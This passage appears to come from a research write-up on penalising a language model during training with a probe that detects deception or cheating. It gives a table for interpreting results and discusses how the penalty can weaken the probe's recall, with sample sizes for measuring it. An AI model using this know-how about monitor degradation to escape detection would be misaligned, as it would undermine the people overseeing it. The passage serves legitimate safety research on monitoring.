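| Lower | Lower than in unpenalised runs | The penalty improved behaviour but probably weakened the probe |
| Lower | Too few bad rollouts to measure | The penalty improved behaviour, and the probe's recall is unknown |
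| About the same | Lower than in unpenalised runs | The penalty weakened the probe without improving behaviour |
| About the same | Equally reduced in both groups | Ordinary training weakened the probe |
| About the same | As high as before training | The penalty had no detectable effect on either |

"About the same" means only that the experiment found no difference, and with five runs per group it could miss a substantial one. If recall has fallen and the probe also misses bad examples in the fixed texts that it used to catch, the activations have shifted and refitting the probe may be enough. If recall has fallen but the probe still catches those examples, the model is probably misbehaving in new ways, and a better probe would need labelled examples of that behaviour.

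A very successful penalty would leave too few bad rollouts to measure recall. The developer could reduce this problem by labelling rollouts throughout training, starting while misbehaviour is still common enough to find. At a checkpoint where 5% of rollouts are bad, labelling 800 would yield about 40 bad ones. These would show how well the probe worked at that checkpoint, but it could still deteriorate later, as the general deception probe did in the coding run where the model never cheated.
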